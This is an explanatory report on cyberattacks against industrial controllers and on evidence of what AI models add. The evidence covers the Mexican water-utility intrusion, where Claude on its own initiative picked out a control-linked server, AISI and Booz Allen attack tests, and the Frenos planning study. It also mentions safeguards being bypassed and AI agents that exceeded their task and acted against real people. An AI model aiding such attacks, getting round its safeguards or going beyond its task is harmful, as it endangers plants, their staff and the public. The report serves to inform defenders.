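Many plants may not be able to keep producing safely under manual control for long. The SANS Institute's 2026 survey asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially capable and 40% did not know. These answers are opinions, not test results. The question was also about continuing production, so a plant outside the 15% might still be able to shut down without hurting anyone.

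Two days may not be long enough. The SANS Institute (2025) found in its previous survey that almost one in five incidents took more than a month to fully remediate. A plant would not necessarily have to run by hand for all of that time, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that the longest shutdown in the 2026 survey lasted a year.

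Security chiefs were much more confident than the practitioners. SANS asked a smaller group of them what would happen if an attack took over their company's entire office IT. All expected their plants to keep running, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, so their answers do not strictly contradict each other, but the 62% would rely on manual controls that many practitioners could not vouch for.

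A written plan only helps if the people who will carry it out have practised it. In 2023, 56% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey had a written and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode, though the question did not cover how long they could keep going. Knowledge is also often concentrated in a few people. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk.

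Staff also need readings that do not come from the PLC, such as a gauge mounted on the vessel. A rehearsal would probably expose a broken gauge, like the sight glass at Texas City, if the people who would have to run the process by hand took part. The security chiefs said that 83% of their practice exercises required the company's IT security staff to attend, but only 58% required these plant managers, engineers and operators.

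## What physical harm have attacks on industrial controllers caused so far?

Attacks on industrial control systems have wrecked machinery, cut off power and heat, spoiled food and started fires. As of November 2026, no government, court or accident investigator is known to have publicly confirmed a death from such an attack. Injuries are rarely reported, and none were reported from the attacks in this table.

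| Attack | Physical effect | Recovery | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 broken centrifuges (an estimate) | Iran replaced the machines | The US and Israel, according to press reports; neither has confirmed it |
| German steel mill, reported in 2014 | Massive damage after staff lost control of a blast furnace | Not public | Unknown |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Blackout for about 225,000 customers | About six hours | Russian military intelligence, according to a US indictment |
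| Ukraine, 2016 | Blackout in part of Kyiv | About an hour | Russian military intelligence, according to the same indictment |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Two emergency shutdowns | The plant restarted after each | An employee of a Russian state institute, according to a US indictment |
| Poland, 2025 | Damaged control devices at wind and solar farms | Power and heat never stopped | Russia, though investigators disagree about which agency |
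| Minnesota, July 2026 | One water plant offline, others on manual control | About 90 minutes at the plant | No official attribution; US officials suspect Iran |
| France, October 2026 | Spoiled food at about 700 sites and at least 15 fires | A day or two for some shops | Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to France; Iran denies it |

### Wrecked machinery

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was the first malware known to have destroyed industrial equipment. It interfered with the controllers of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The operators saw normal readings while the machines were failing, so they had no reason to step in. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used UN inspectors' reports to estimate that Stuxnet had broken about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The estimate is uncertain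 because this type of centrifuge often broke down on its own. Iran admitted that malicious software had affected a limited number of centrifuges. It replaced the broken ones, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. Neither government has officially confirmed this, though few specialists doubt it.

Much less is publicly known about the attack on the German steel mill. In its annual report for 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described an attack in which so many controls failed that staff could not shut down a blast furnace in the normal way. The BSI called the damage massive. It did not name the mill, the attackers or the date, and it mentioned no injuries. It is also unclear whether the attackers meant to damage the furnace. They may have disabled controls without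 understanding what would follow. The case rests on a few paragraphs from a credible agency, which are good evidence that something serious happened but explain little about how.

Little has been officially confirmed about a later attack on the steel industry. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published footage that appeared to show molten steel spilling and starting a fire at a plant in Iran. Workers had left the area shortly before, and the group said it had taken care not to hurt anyone. The steel company said the attack had failed.

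### Power and heat

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and left about 225,000 customers without power. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored supply within about six hours. The distributors' control systems took much longer to repair, and staff had to run parts of the network manually for months. On 17 December 2016, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

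The 2016 attackers may have wanted more than a blackout. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable devices that protect the grid from electrical faults. In his reconstruction, engineers hurrying to restore power would then have damaged their own equipment. That part of the attack failed, but if Slowik is right, the attack was more dangerous than the length of the outage suggests.

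The attribution of the Ukraine attacks is among the strongest on record. In 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over both blackouts and several other attacks. Russia denies involvement, and no court has tried the officers.

An attack on heating in the Ukrainian city of Lviv may have put more people at risk than either blackout. According to the security company Dragos, it left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in January 2024, when temperatures were below freezing. Dragos did not report any illness among residents, but it was investigating the heating controllers and would have been unlikely to learn of any.

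Poland came close to a similar outage on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national incident response team, describes how intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. Dragos reported that some of the farms' control equipment was beyond repair. At the heating plant, security software blocked a destructive program and the heat stayed on.

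Investigators agree that the evidence points to Russia but disagree about which agency was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that Western governments associate with Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. The Slovak security company ESET attributed the malware, with medium confidence, to the Russian military intelligence unit blamed for the Ukrainian blackouts. CERT Polska also suspected that a language model had written part of the file-wiping program used against the manufacturer. That program destroyed data on ordinary computers and did not operate any machinery.

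### Triton and the safety system

In 2017 intruders got into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, was the first known to target such a system. In June and again in August, the tampering caused a fault and the safety system shut the plant down. The company lost production, but nobody was hurt.

The attackers may have caused the shutdowns by mistake. If the tampered safety system had raised no fault, the plant could have kept running without one of its main protections, and staff would not have known. An accident would still have required the process to enter a dangerous state, either because the attackers pushed it there or because something broke. Investigators have not established whether the attackers planned to push it there, wait for something to break, or do neither.

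The US Treasury sanctioned a Russian state research institute over Triton in 2020. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of one of its employees, who has not stood trial.

### The Oldsmar water plant

In February 2021, a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had taken over a computer at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000 people, and greatly increased the dose of lye, a caustic chemical used to control acidity. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the problem first.

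The Oldsmar incident caused no physical harm and should not count as a confirmed attack, although it became a standard example of a cyberattack that nearly poisoned a town. In 2023, the former city manager called it a "non-event" and said that an employee had probably caused it by accident. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. An outsider may still have been involved.

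The case also shows that a story can persist after the evidence for it has been discredited. The sheriff gave his account three days after the event, and newspapers around the world repeated it. The correction came two years later and reached far fewer people.

### American water systems in 2026

In July 2026 US agencies updated their April warning about tampering with controllers, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The agencies assessed that a group affiliated with Iran was trying to cause disruption in the United States, and that its targets included local governments, water utilities and the energy sector. In a few cases, the activity had disrupted operations and caused financial loss. In the July version, the agencies also reported finding that the intruders had disabled shutdown and alarm logic.

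That finding is more worrying than the losses. Disabling an alarm has no visible effect while the process behaves normally, so a plant could run for weeks without its staff knowing they had lost that protection. As with the steam-heated vessel, a later wrong command would be far more likely to cause an accident. A separate safety system would limit the damage, but small waterworks may not have one.

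Days after the update, on 26 and 27 July, intruders attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The worst reported effect was in Braham, a small city north of Minneapolis, where the well and the treatment plant stopped. The mayor said the city isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota’s water*. The water tower held enough to supply residents in the meantime.

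Other places lost automatic controls or communications but kept their services running by hand. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* names Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain among them. Officials in each community said the water remained safe and uncontaminated. Michigan then disclosed attacks on nine of its water systems, also with no reported effect on public health.

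Of more than 40 systems across the two states, one is known to have stopped treating water, and its customers may not have noticed. This is largely because the water tower stores hours of supply and delivers it by gravity, without relying on the controllers. A longer outage, or one during a large fire, could have left customers or firefighters short of water.

It is still unclear who was responsible in Minnesota. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was the likely culprit, according to officials quoted in several newspapers, but investigators regarded that view as preliminary. The agencies based it partly on the lack of a ransom demand, which would also be consistent with someone hacking for amusement. President Trump rejected the Iranian explanation and blamed Minnesota officials for incompetence, Straight Arrow News reports. As of 9 November, the US government had not officially named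 a culprit, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

An attacker's command can succeed without putting anyone in danger. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and left it open for about four hours. The river below could carry many times the extra flow, and nobody was hurt. Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

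### Overheated refrigeration in France

On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders raised the temperature of refrigerators and freezers in shops across France. The owner of the Intermarché chain said the intruders heated fridges at around 150 of its stores to 50°C for six hours, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges, sparking fires and spoiling food*. In the morning, staff found melted ice cream and ruined meat, and the company threw away all the affected food to protect its customers.

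Some of the equipment caught fire. French intelligence and cyber agencies counted at least 15 fires in a report, according to The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026). Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados* says the Paris prosecutor's office put the number at about 20. By either count, two or three in every hundred affected sites had a fire. Intermarché's owner said it knew of smoke at some shops but no fires.

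Press accounts of the attack report no injuries or food poisoning. The shops were mostly empty at that hour, which probably helped prevent injuries. But a fire at night in a shop below a block of flats could kill residents. Prosecutors are investigating offences that include causing damage by means dangerous to people.

#### How many sites?

Early reports put the number of affected stores anywhere from 80 to several hundred because each covered different shops. Carrefour counted 80 of its own supermarkets. Monoprix said that 5% of its roughly 490 French stores were affected, or about 25. The figure for Intermarché was around 150, but the broadcaster BFMTV counted about 300 when it included Netto, a discount chain with the same owner. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) includes that count and gives fewer than 100 stores for Coopérative U.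 Agence France-Presse reported more than 100 for the same chain, according to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*.

The highest of these figures add up to a little over 500, but the official total is 700. A French minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament two days after the attack that 700 of 10,000 sites had been affected, according to The Indian Express, and the agencies gave the same number in their November report. The difference of nearly 200 is plausible because the total also covers chains that had published no figures, independent shops, small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. "About 700 commercial sites" is therefore a better description than "700 supermarkets". The total does not show how many sites lost all their stock and how many lost a single cabinet.

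Cost estimates are rougher. Intermarché's chief executive spoke of tens of millions of euros nationwide, and its owner expected to lose several million itself. Diario TI found no official total.

#### Who did it, and did they use AI?

On 9 November, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In their advisory, the US agencies had blamed the same unit for earlier attacks on PLCs. French investigators cited the attackers' digital infrastructure, similarities to the unit's other intrusions, and traces of Farsi. Some internet addresses also led to devices in Iran, and a news outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October.

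Traces of a language are weak evidence because anyone can plant them. The shared infrastructure is stronger evidence, though outsiders have to trust the agencies' account of it. Microsoft had privately reached the same conclusion at least two weeks earlier, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Prosecutors have requested international arrest warrants, but no court has tested the evidence, and Iran rejects the accusation. The attribution is still firmer than the one for Minnesota.

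No evidence of AI use had emerged by 19 October, according to Arab 48's *التحقيقات تكشف تفاصيل حادثة اختراق 700 متجر في فرنسا* (2026), which summarises reports by NBC and the Guardian. Press accounts of the November attribution do not mention AI either. This is weak evidence that AI was not used, since a script written by a language model may look the same as one written by a person. But the attack did not need AI. Ken Munro of the British security company Pen Test Partners called it relatively simple and within the reach of skilled teenagers. Saher Naumaan of the security company Proofpoint told Reuters that the attack was less a measure of Iran's ability than of "how exposed these systems are".

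The next section covers two cases in which AI use is better documented, an intrusion at a Mexican water utility and an August 2026 US advisory about AI-generated scripts.

#### The blood banks

A second wave of attacks on refrigeration began on 2 November and hit more than 100 establishments across Europe. The attackers also raised the temperature settings of cold rooms at three French blood banks. The national blood service supplies about 1,900 hospitals and other health facilities, so losing a large amount of stored blood could have harmed patients far from the cold rooms.

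The service's monitoring and alarm systems detected the change quickly, and employees moved the blood to other sites without losing any, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026). Having other places to store the blood mattered as much as the alarms. In the October attack on the shops, the intruders had disabled alerts, and many staff learned of the problem when they came to work. If the blood banks' alarms ran separately from the refrigeration supplier's equipment, as their success suggests, they were the independent protection layer that the shops lacked.

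The blood service said that the attack had hit a supplier and that the service itself was not the direct target. An intruder who wanted to spoil groceries could therefore have endangered patients without knowing it. French officials have not said who carried out the November attacks. Lupovis, a security company, saw suspicious activity in late October from hosting services that it associates with Russian groups, but other attackers can rent the same services.

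Similar failures occurred in August at shops on US military bases. Early reports mentioned about a dozen and later ones at least six. According to Reuters, Pentagon investigators suspect a cyberattack, possibly by Iran, but the Pentagon has not officially said that one took place.

### Injuries and deaths

The clearest reported injuries from interference with a control system came in January 2008 in the Polish city of Łódź. Police said a 14-year-old boy had taken control of the points on the city's tram tracks. Four trams derailed and 12 people were hurt, according to press reports at the time. It is unclear from those reports whether a PLC operated the points, so a strict count of attacks on PLCs might exclude the case. The confirmed toll is therefore no deaths and either 12 injuries or none, depending on whether this case is counted.

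Cyberattacks on systems other than industrial controllers have contributed to at least one death. In June 2024, criminals attacked the computers of a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood result was one of several contributing factors. The hospital found this only because it investigated the patient's death.

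Without such investigations, deaths from lost services may be missing from the record. Explosions are harder to overlook, so the absence of any confirmed mass-casualty attack is much better evidence that none has happened. But investigators can attribute an explosion to an attack only if they look for signs of one and the controllers' records survive.

### What goes unreported

The record includes only attacks that someone noticed, recognised as attacks and made public. Triton almost went unrecognised. According to Julian Gutmanis, one of the specialists who later investigated it, the plant did not recognise the June shutdown as an attack, and the intruders were still there in August. A less thorough company might have blamed both shutdowns on faulty equipment.

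Companies also have reasons to keep attacks quiet, including fear of lawsuits, embarrassment and further attacks. The attack on the German steel mill is publicly known only because the BSI included a few paragraphs about it in a report. About a third of the organisations in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey reported an OT incident, far more than reach the news. Most of these incidents were probably minor, but the survey doesn't show how many came close to hurting someone.

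Reports can also overstate the harm, as they did at Oldsmar. TechRadar's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir piraté les congélateurs de 700 supermarchés* mentions in passing that an attack disabled a British power plant for several days in August 2026. It does not name the plant or give a source, and it places the Minnesota attacks in the wrong month. The outage should not be counted until someone confirms it.

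Nobody can calculate how often an attack on a controller leads to injury, because the number of attacks is unknown and the injuries are too few to support a rate. Most recorded attacks were also carried out by people who may not have wanted to kill anyone. Several had the access to do more damage than they did, so the low toll reflects their choices as well as the plants' protections.

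## What has AI been shown to add to such attacks?

Nobody has publicly tied AI to any of the physical damage described in the previous section, including the overheated fridges in France and the stopped water plant in Minnesota. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the same is true of attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states over the six months to October, some of which caused flooding or a loss of pressure. The closest case is the file-wiping program in Poland, which a language model may have partly written, but it destroyed only data.

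The evidence about what AI adds comes from two accounts of intruders who used it without causing any known physical harm, and from tests in which researchers had AI models attack imitation networks. The accounts describe real attackers and real targets, but investigators saw only part of what happened. In a test, researchers can record everything the model does, but they also decide how hard the target is to break into and how much help the model gets.

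### A water utility in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The security company Gambit recovered many of the intruder's files and asked Dragos to help with the part concerning a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area.

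Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them AI-written scripts. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. OpenAI confirmed that the intruder had used one of its models to analyse and summarise material, and it banned the accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

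The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server linking the office network to the systems that monitor and control the waterworks. It identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. Nobody had asked it to look for industrial equipment, and Dragos saw no sign that the intruder knew much about such equipment or had set out to attack any. The attempt to get into the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems another way.

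A data thief who might have overlooked the waterworks tried to break into it because a model identified it. Some utilities may have been safer than their defences alone would have made them, because the people who broke into their office computers didn't recognise what else was there. Utilities lose that protection if intruders can use a model to recognise it.

Dragos also found that AI saved the intruder a lot of time. Claude identified the server within hours of the break-in, and work on the intruder's tools that would normally take days or weeks took hours. Dragos based these comparisons on its experience of how long such work usually takes, since nobody carried out the same intrusion without AI.

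The intruder never reached even the lowest level of access in the first section, which is reading the plant's data, so the case provides no evidence about what would have happened beyond the server. Claude might have misunderstood the pumps completely, or it might have worked out how to flood a street. Claude picked out the machine "without being asked", but a person had chosen the water company as the victim and ordered the survey in which Claude found it.

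Investigators know all this only because Gambit recovered the files. An intruder who protects their files better may leave no sign of having used AI, so one documented case is weak evidence of how many there have been. Dragos sells monitoring systems to industrial companies, and one of its conclusions is that those companies need better monitoring. But it has not exaggerated the case, and in the same article it complains that public discussion has amplified "fear and hype" about AI attacks on infrastructure.

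### The August 2026 advisory

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published the US warning about AI-generated scripts, mentioned in the first section, on 19 August 2026 as *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. Attackers were looking for poorly protected, internet-accessible controllers in the United States and using AI to write the scripts that interacted with them. The sectors they targeted most were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

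These attackers got further than the intruder in Mexico. The agencies say they were both reading and writing data on controllers, so at least some of them had a degree of write access. They also faced fewer obstacles, because someone who can reach a controller directly from the internet does not have to find a route through an office network first.

The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA thought the attackers were probably studying their targets and testing their tools so they could cause disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

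The advisory reports no injuries, damaged machines or interrupted service. It describes real activity and calls the danger "not a theoretical risk", but the safety incidents and damaged equipment it lists are consequences that could follow from that activity. It also doesn't name the attackers or say how many controllers they reached.

The advisory also doesn't explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the scripts. They may have good evidence that they can't publish, such as intelligence about the attackers, but outsiders can't check the finding. The advisory is still the best public evidence that attackers have used AI against industrial controllers, and not only against the office computers around them.

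### The Cooling Tower tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attempt attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where researchers can run attacks without touching real systems. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, and the other, called Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

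The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Models got further when they could use more computing power on an attempt. Each tenfold increase brought roughly the same additional progress, and the researchers did not see the gains stop. A model's failure in a range may therefore mean only that the attempt ended too early.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the office attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it got stuck in the office-network part of the range. It never reached the controllers, so the test did not show how it would have handled them. AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

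OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then failed in the same part of the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. At that point, no AI model had completed an industrial attack in AISI's tests.

It was out of date by the end of May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the office attack in 6 of 10. Because this version was not a new product, even someone who followed every product launch could have missed the change.

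The model completed the whole simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can do so, but ten attempts are too few to measure how reliably. Three successes would be unsurprising for a model whose true success rate was anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

Cooling Tower was also easier to attack than a well-run plant would be. The model started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in. The networks were small and had no defensive software, and nobody was defending them. Setting off an alert had no consequences for the model, whereas in a real company an alert might lead somebody to disconnect the intruder within minutes. AISI says it is unclear from the evidence how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

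The seven failures are hard to interpret because a failed attempt could have different effects in a real plant. In a range, it does no damage and the researchers start again. In a real plant, it may alert the staff. But control equipment can be sensitive to unexpected messages, and Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt a plant. A clumsy attacker may therefore stop a pump without getting control of it.

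Even a successful attempt in a cyber range shows only that a model can get through a network and interfere with a simulated control system, not whether people would be hurt in a real plant.

### Later results on office networks

AISI does not appear to have published a Cooling Tower result for any newer model. This may be partly because it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an August incident in which AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

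In December it published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the office and research network of a fictional company, not a power station. The range has stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The results still matter for industrial attacks because the models had been getting stuck in the office network in Cooling Tower.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about 43 hours and $429 with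 GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

A setup mistake made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though they still had no login details. Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching, and AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, cautioned that success on this simulated network does not mean AI can reliably break into every well-protected company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

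AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work. An attacker using a public version has to get past these, though that is not always hard. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. In the Mexican case, an intruder got a great deal of help from commercial models despite whatever safeguards they had.

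The December results give plant owners less reason to rely on the office network as a barrier than they seemed to have in April. The results don't show whether the models could get past the next barrier, between the office and the plant, or what they would do with access to a controller.

### Real controllers in a laboratory

On 6 October 2026, the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published a test of AI models on real industrial equipment. An isolated laboratory in Virginia was set up to represent a factory, with hundreds of devices, including PLCs, operator displays, a motor and a robotic arm. The models met all eight of the company's objectives, according to Help Net Security. In the last test, they found the arm, took control of it and moved it.

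In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control network. In another, a model got far enough that it could send commands to the controllers and falsify the operators' screens, which would let an attacker start a problem and hide it.

According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the testers gave the models only the boundaries of the network and general directions, with no engineering documents. The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a weakness or doing anything physical. The test therefore shows what a model can do when a person supervises each dangerous step. A human attacker could easily provide that supervision, so the test is better evidence about misuse than about what an AI agent would do alone.

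A score of eight out of eight also leaves out some failures along the way. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting on a motor prevented the model from starting it remotely. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged their actions, but often the models then tried something else, which worked. In a real factory, the outcome might depend on whether anyone responded to the warnings in the meantime.

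Moving a robotic arm is a physical effect that would endanger a person standing next to it, but it does not show that a model could make a vessel burst or a tank overflow. That requires pushing a process past protections that do not depend on the network. The findings are preliminary, and the company has not named the two models it used. It also offers security services to the kind of organisation it is warning. Help Net Security reports that the models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done. The main difference was that one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

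### The Frenos study of attack plans

Frenos, a company that sells industrial cybersecurity products, tested planning instead of action. In October 2026 it published a study of ten AI models that attempted 2,520 complete plans for attacks on industrial systems. Six were frontier models, meaning the most capable available, and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives these success rates:

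| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three strongest frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Other three frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos told each model about the target, what access it already had, which actions were available and what the goal was. The model then planned the steps, and the researchers checked in a simulation whether the plan would have reached the goal. The models did not have to find a target, get in or learn how the plant works, which is much of the job, so a score of 90% does not mean that a model can break into nine out of ten waterworks.

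Frenos acknowledged that the models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they did not have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The company also said it had not shown that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. But its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that a better one could have given the models "more of an edge".

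The differences between the models' scores are hard to explain because Frenos did not name the models. The weaker frontier models may be older, worse at planning or more likely to refuse. Yeni Şafak links the difference between commercial and open-weight models to gaps in their safeguards, but weak safeguards should raise a model's score, other things being equal, because the model would refuse less often.

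The open-weight result may deserve the most attention, because the best of these models scored higher than three of the six frontier models, and no company can ban a user who runs a model on their own computer. But a 36% success rate is much less useful to an attacker than to a researcher. Frenos could use a simulator to check which plans worked, while an attacker without one would have many plausible plans, most of them wrong.

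Experts can also use AI to speed up harder technical work. Researchers at the security company Forescout got an AI-assisted attack on a PLC to work, but it required "significant researcher input" and specialist expertise, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*.

Security companies have an interest in alarming results, so independent tests on industrial systems would be valuable. AISI has ranges for such tests, and the US government now has a testbed called Stormbreaker, described in the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026).

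### Does AI add speed or expertise?

Dragos and the US agencies seem to disagree about what AI contributes. Dragos says that current models provide no "novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS means industrial control systems, and OT means operational technology) and that they mattered in Mexico because they saved time and effort. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools for attacking such systems.

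The agencies and Dragos disagree much less than they first appear to. The agencies describe attackers using AI and public information to exploit known weaknesses, and do not claim that AI has produced a new kind of attack. Dragos agrees that attackers need less skill and knowledge of OT as the models improve. It says that the intruder in Mexico showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and that Claude supplied it.

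Some of the confusion comes from the word "novel", because the ability Claude showed was new to this intruder but not to specialists, who have long been able to recognise a link to a control system. According to Dragos, the best attackers still can't do anything they couldn't do before. Both accounts suggest, however, that more people can now do what used to take a specialist.

Dragos and the agencies disagree about how large the change is and how far it has gone. In May, Dragos said that in its real-world investigations it had not found attackers using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and it thought talk of this was partly hype. In August, the agencies described AI-assisted attacks on poorly protected controllers as a "high-probability" scenario. These claims are about different events. An attacker can use an AI-written script to change a value in an exposed controller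 without an AI system running the whole operation or anyone noticing a physical effect.

Dragos and the agencies also had different evidence. Dragos was writing about an intrusion that had failed before it reached the control systems, while the agencies were writing three months later about attackers who were already interacting with controllers. Events in those three months may explain some of their disagreement. In Booz Allen's October test, the models used familiar methods, consistent with Dragos's view, but did the work of several specialists with little guidance, as the agencies would expect.

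Nobody has measured how much AI helps people attack industrial systems, which is what the two sides disagree about. Researchers could measure it by giving people with different levels of skill the same industrial target, letting half of them use AI, and comparing how far they got. The tests described here mostly measured what models could do themselves. According to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker in the Zero Energy test. The agencies' "dramatically" and Dragos's more cautious view are therefore both expert judgements.

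Knowing how to break into a control system is also different from understanding the process it controls. Help Net Security's August article reports findings from the security company Kaspersky, whose researchers described many recent attempts to interfere with industrial equipment as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The article argues that attackers have mostly lacked the engineering knowledge to do serious damage, and that this gap is starting to close with the Mexican case. The case is weak evidence for that, because recognising a computer that led to a waterworks, as Claude did, takes far less engineering knowledge than working out which change to the pumps would hurt someone.

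## Could an AI system cause physical harm that nobody intended?

An AI system could cause physical harm without anyone intending it. Unlike an intruder, an AI system that the owner installs starts with access to the plant and years of data on how its process behaves, so an ordinary mistake may be enough to move a valve the wrong way. An AI agent with an unrelated job might also reach a controller that nobody meant it to use. In either case, harm would still require a dangerous process, failed protections and a person nearby.

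In their guidance, government agencies describe how installed AI could fail, but they cite no accident that it has caused. In tests that three institutions disclosed in the summer of 2026, AI agents exceeded their task and attacked real organisations, but nobody has reported that the agents reached industrial equipment.

### How many plants let AI change the process?

According to Help Net Security, 37% of organisations in SANS's 2026 survey on AI threats to industrial systems had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the systems already running, 26% could send "data or commands" to the plant's controls, usually through the cloud, and another 26% of respondents were unsure whether theirs could.

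The 37% includes pilots, and the first 26% is a share of running deployments, not of all organisations. If the same people answered both questions, fewer than one in ten of the organisations had a running AI system that they knew could write to their controls. Including everyone who was unsure raises that to just under one in five at most. "Data or commands" may cover a system that only posts a forecast on the operator display as well as one that changes a setpoint.

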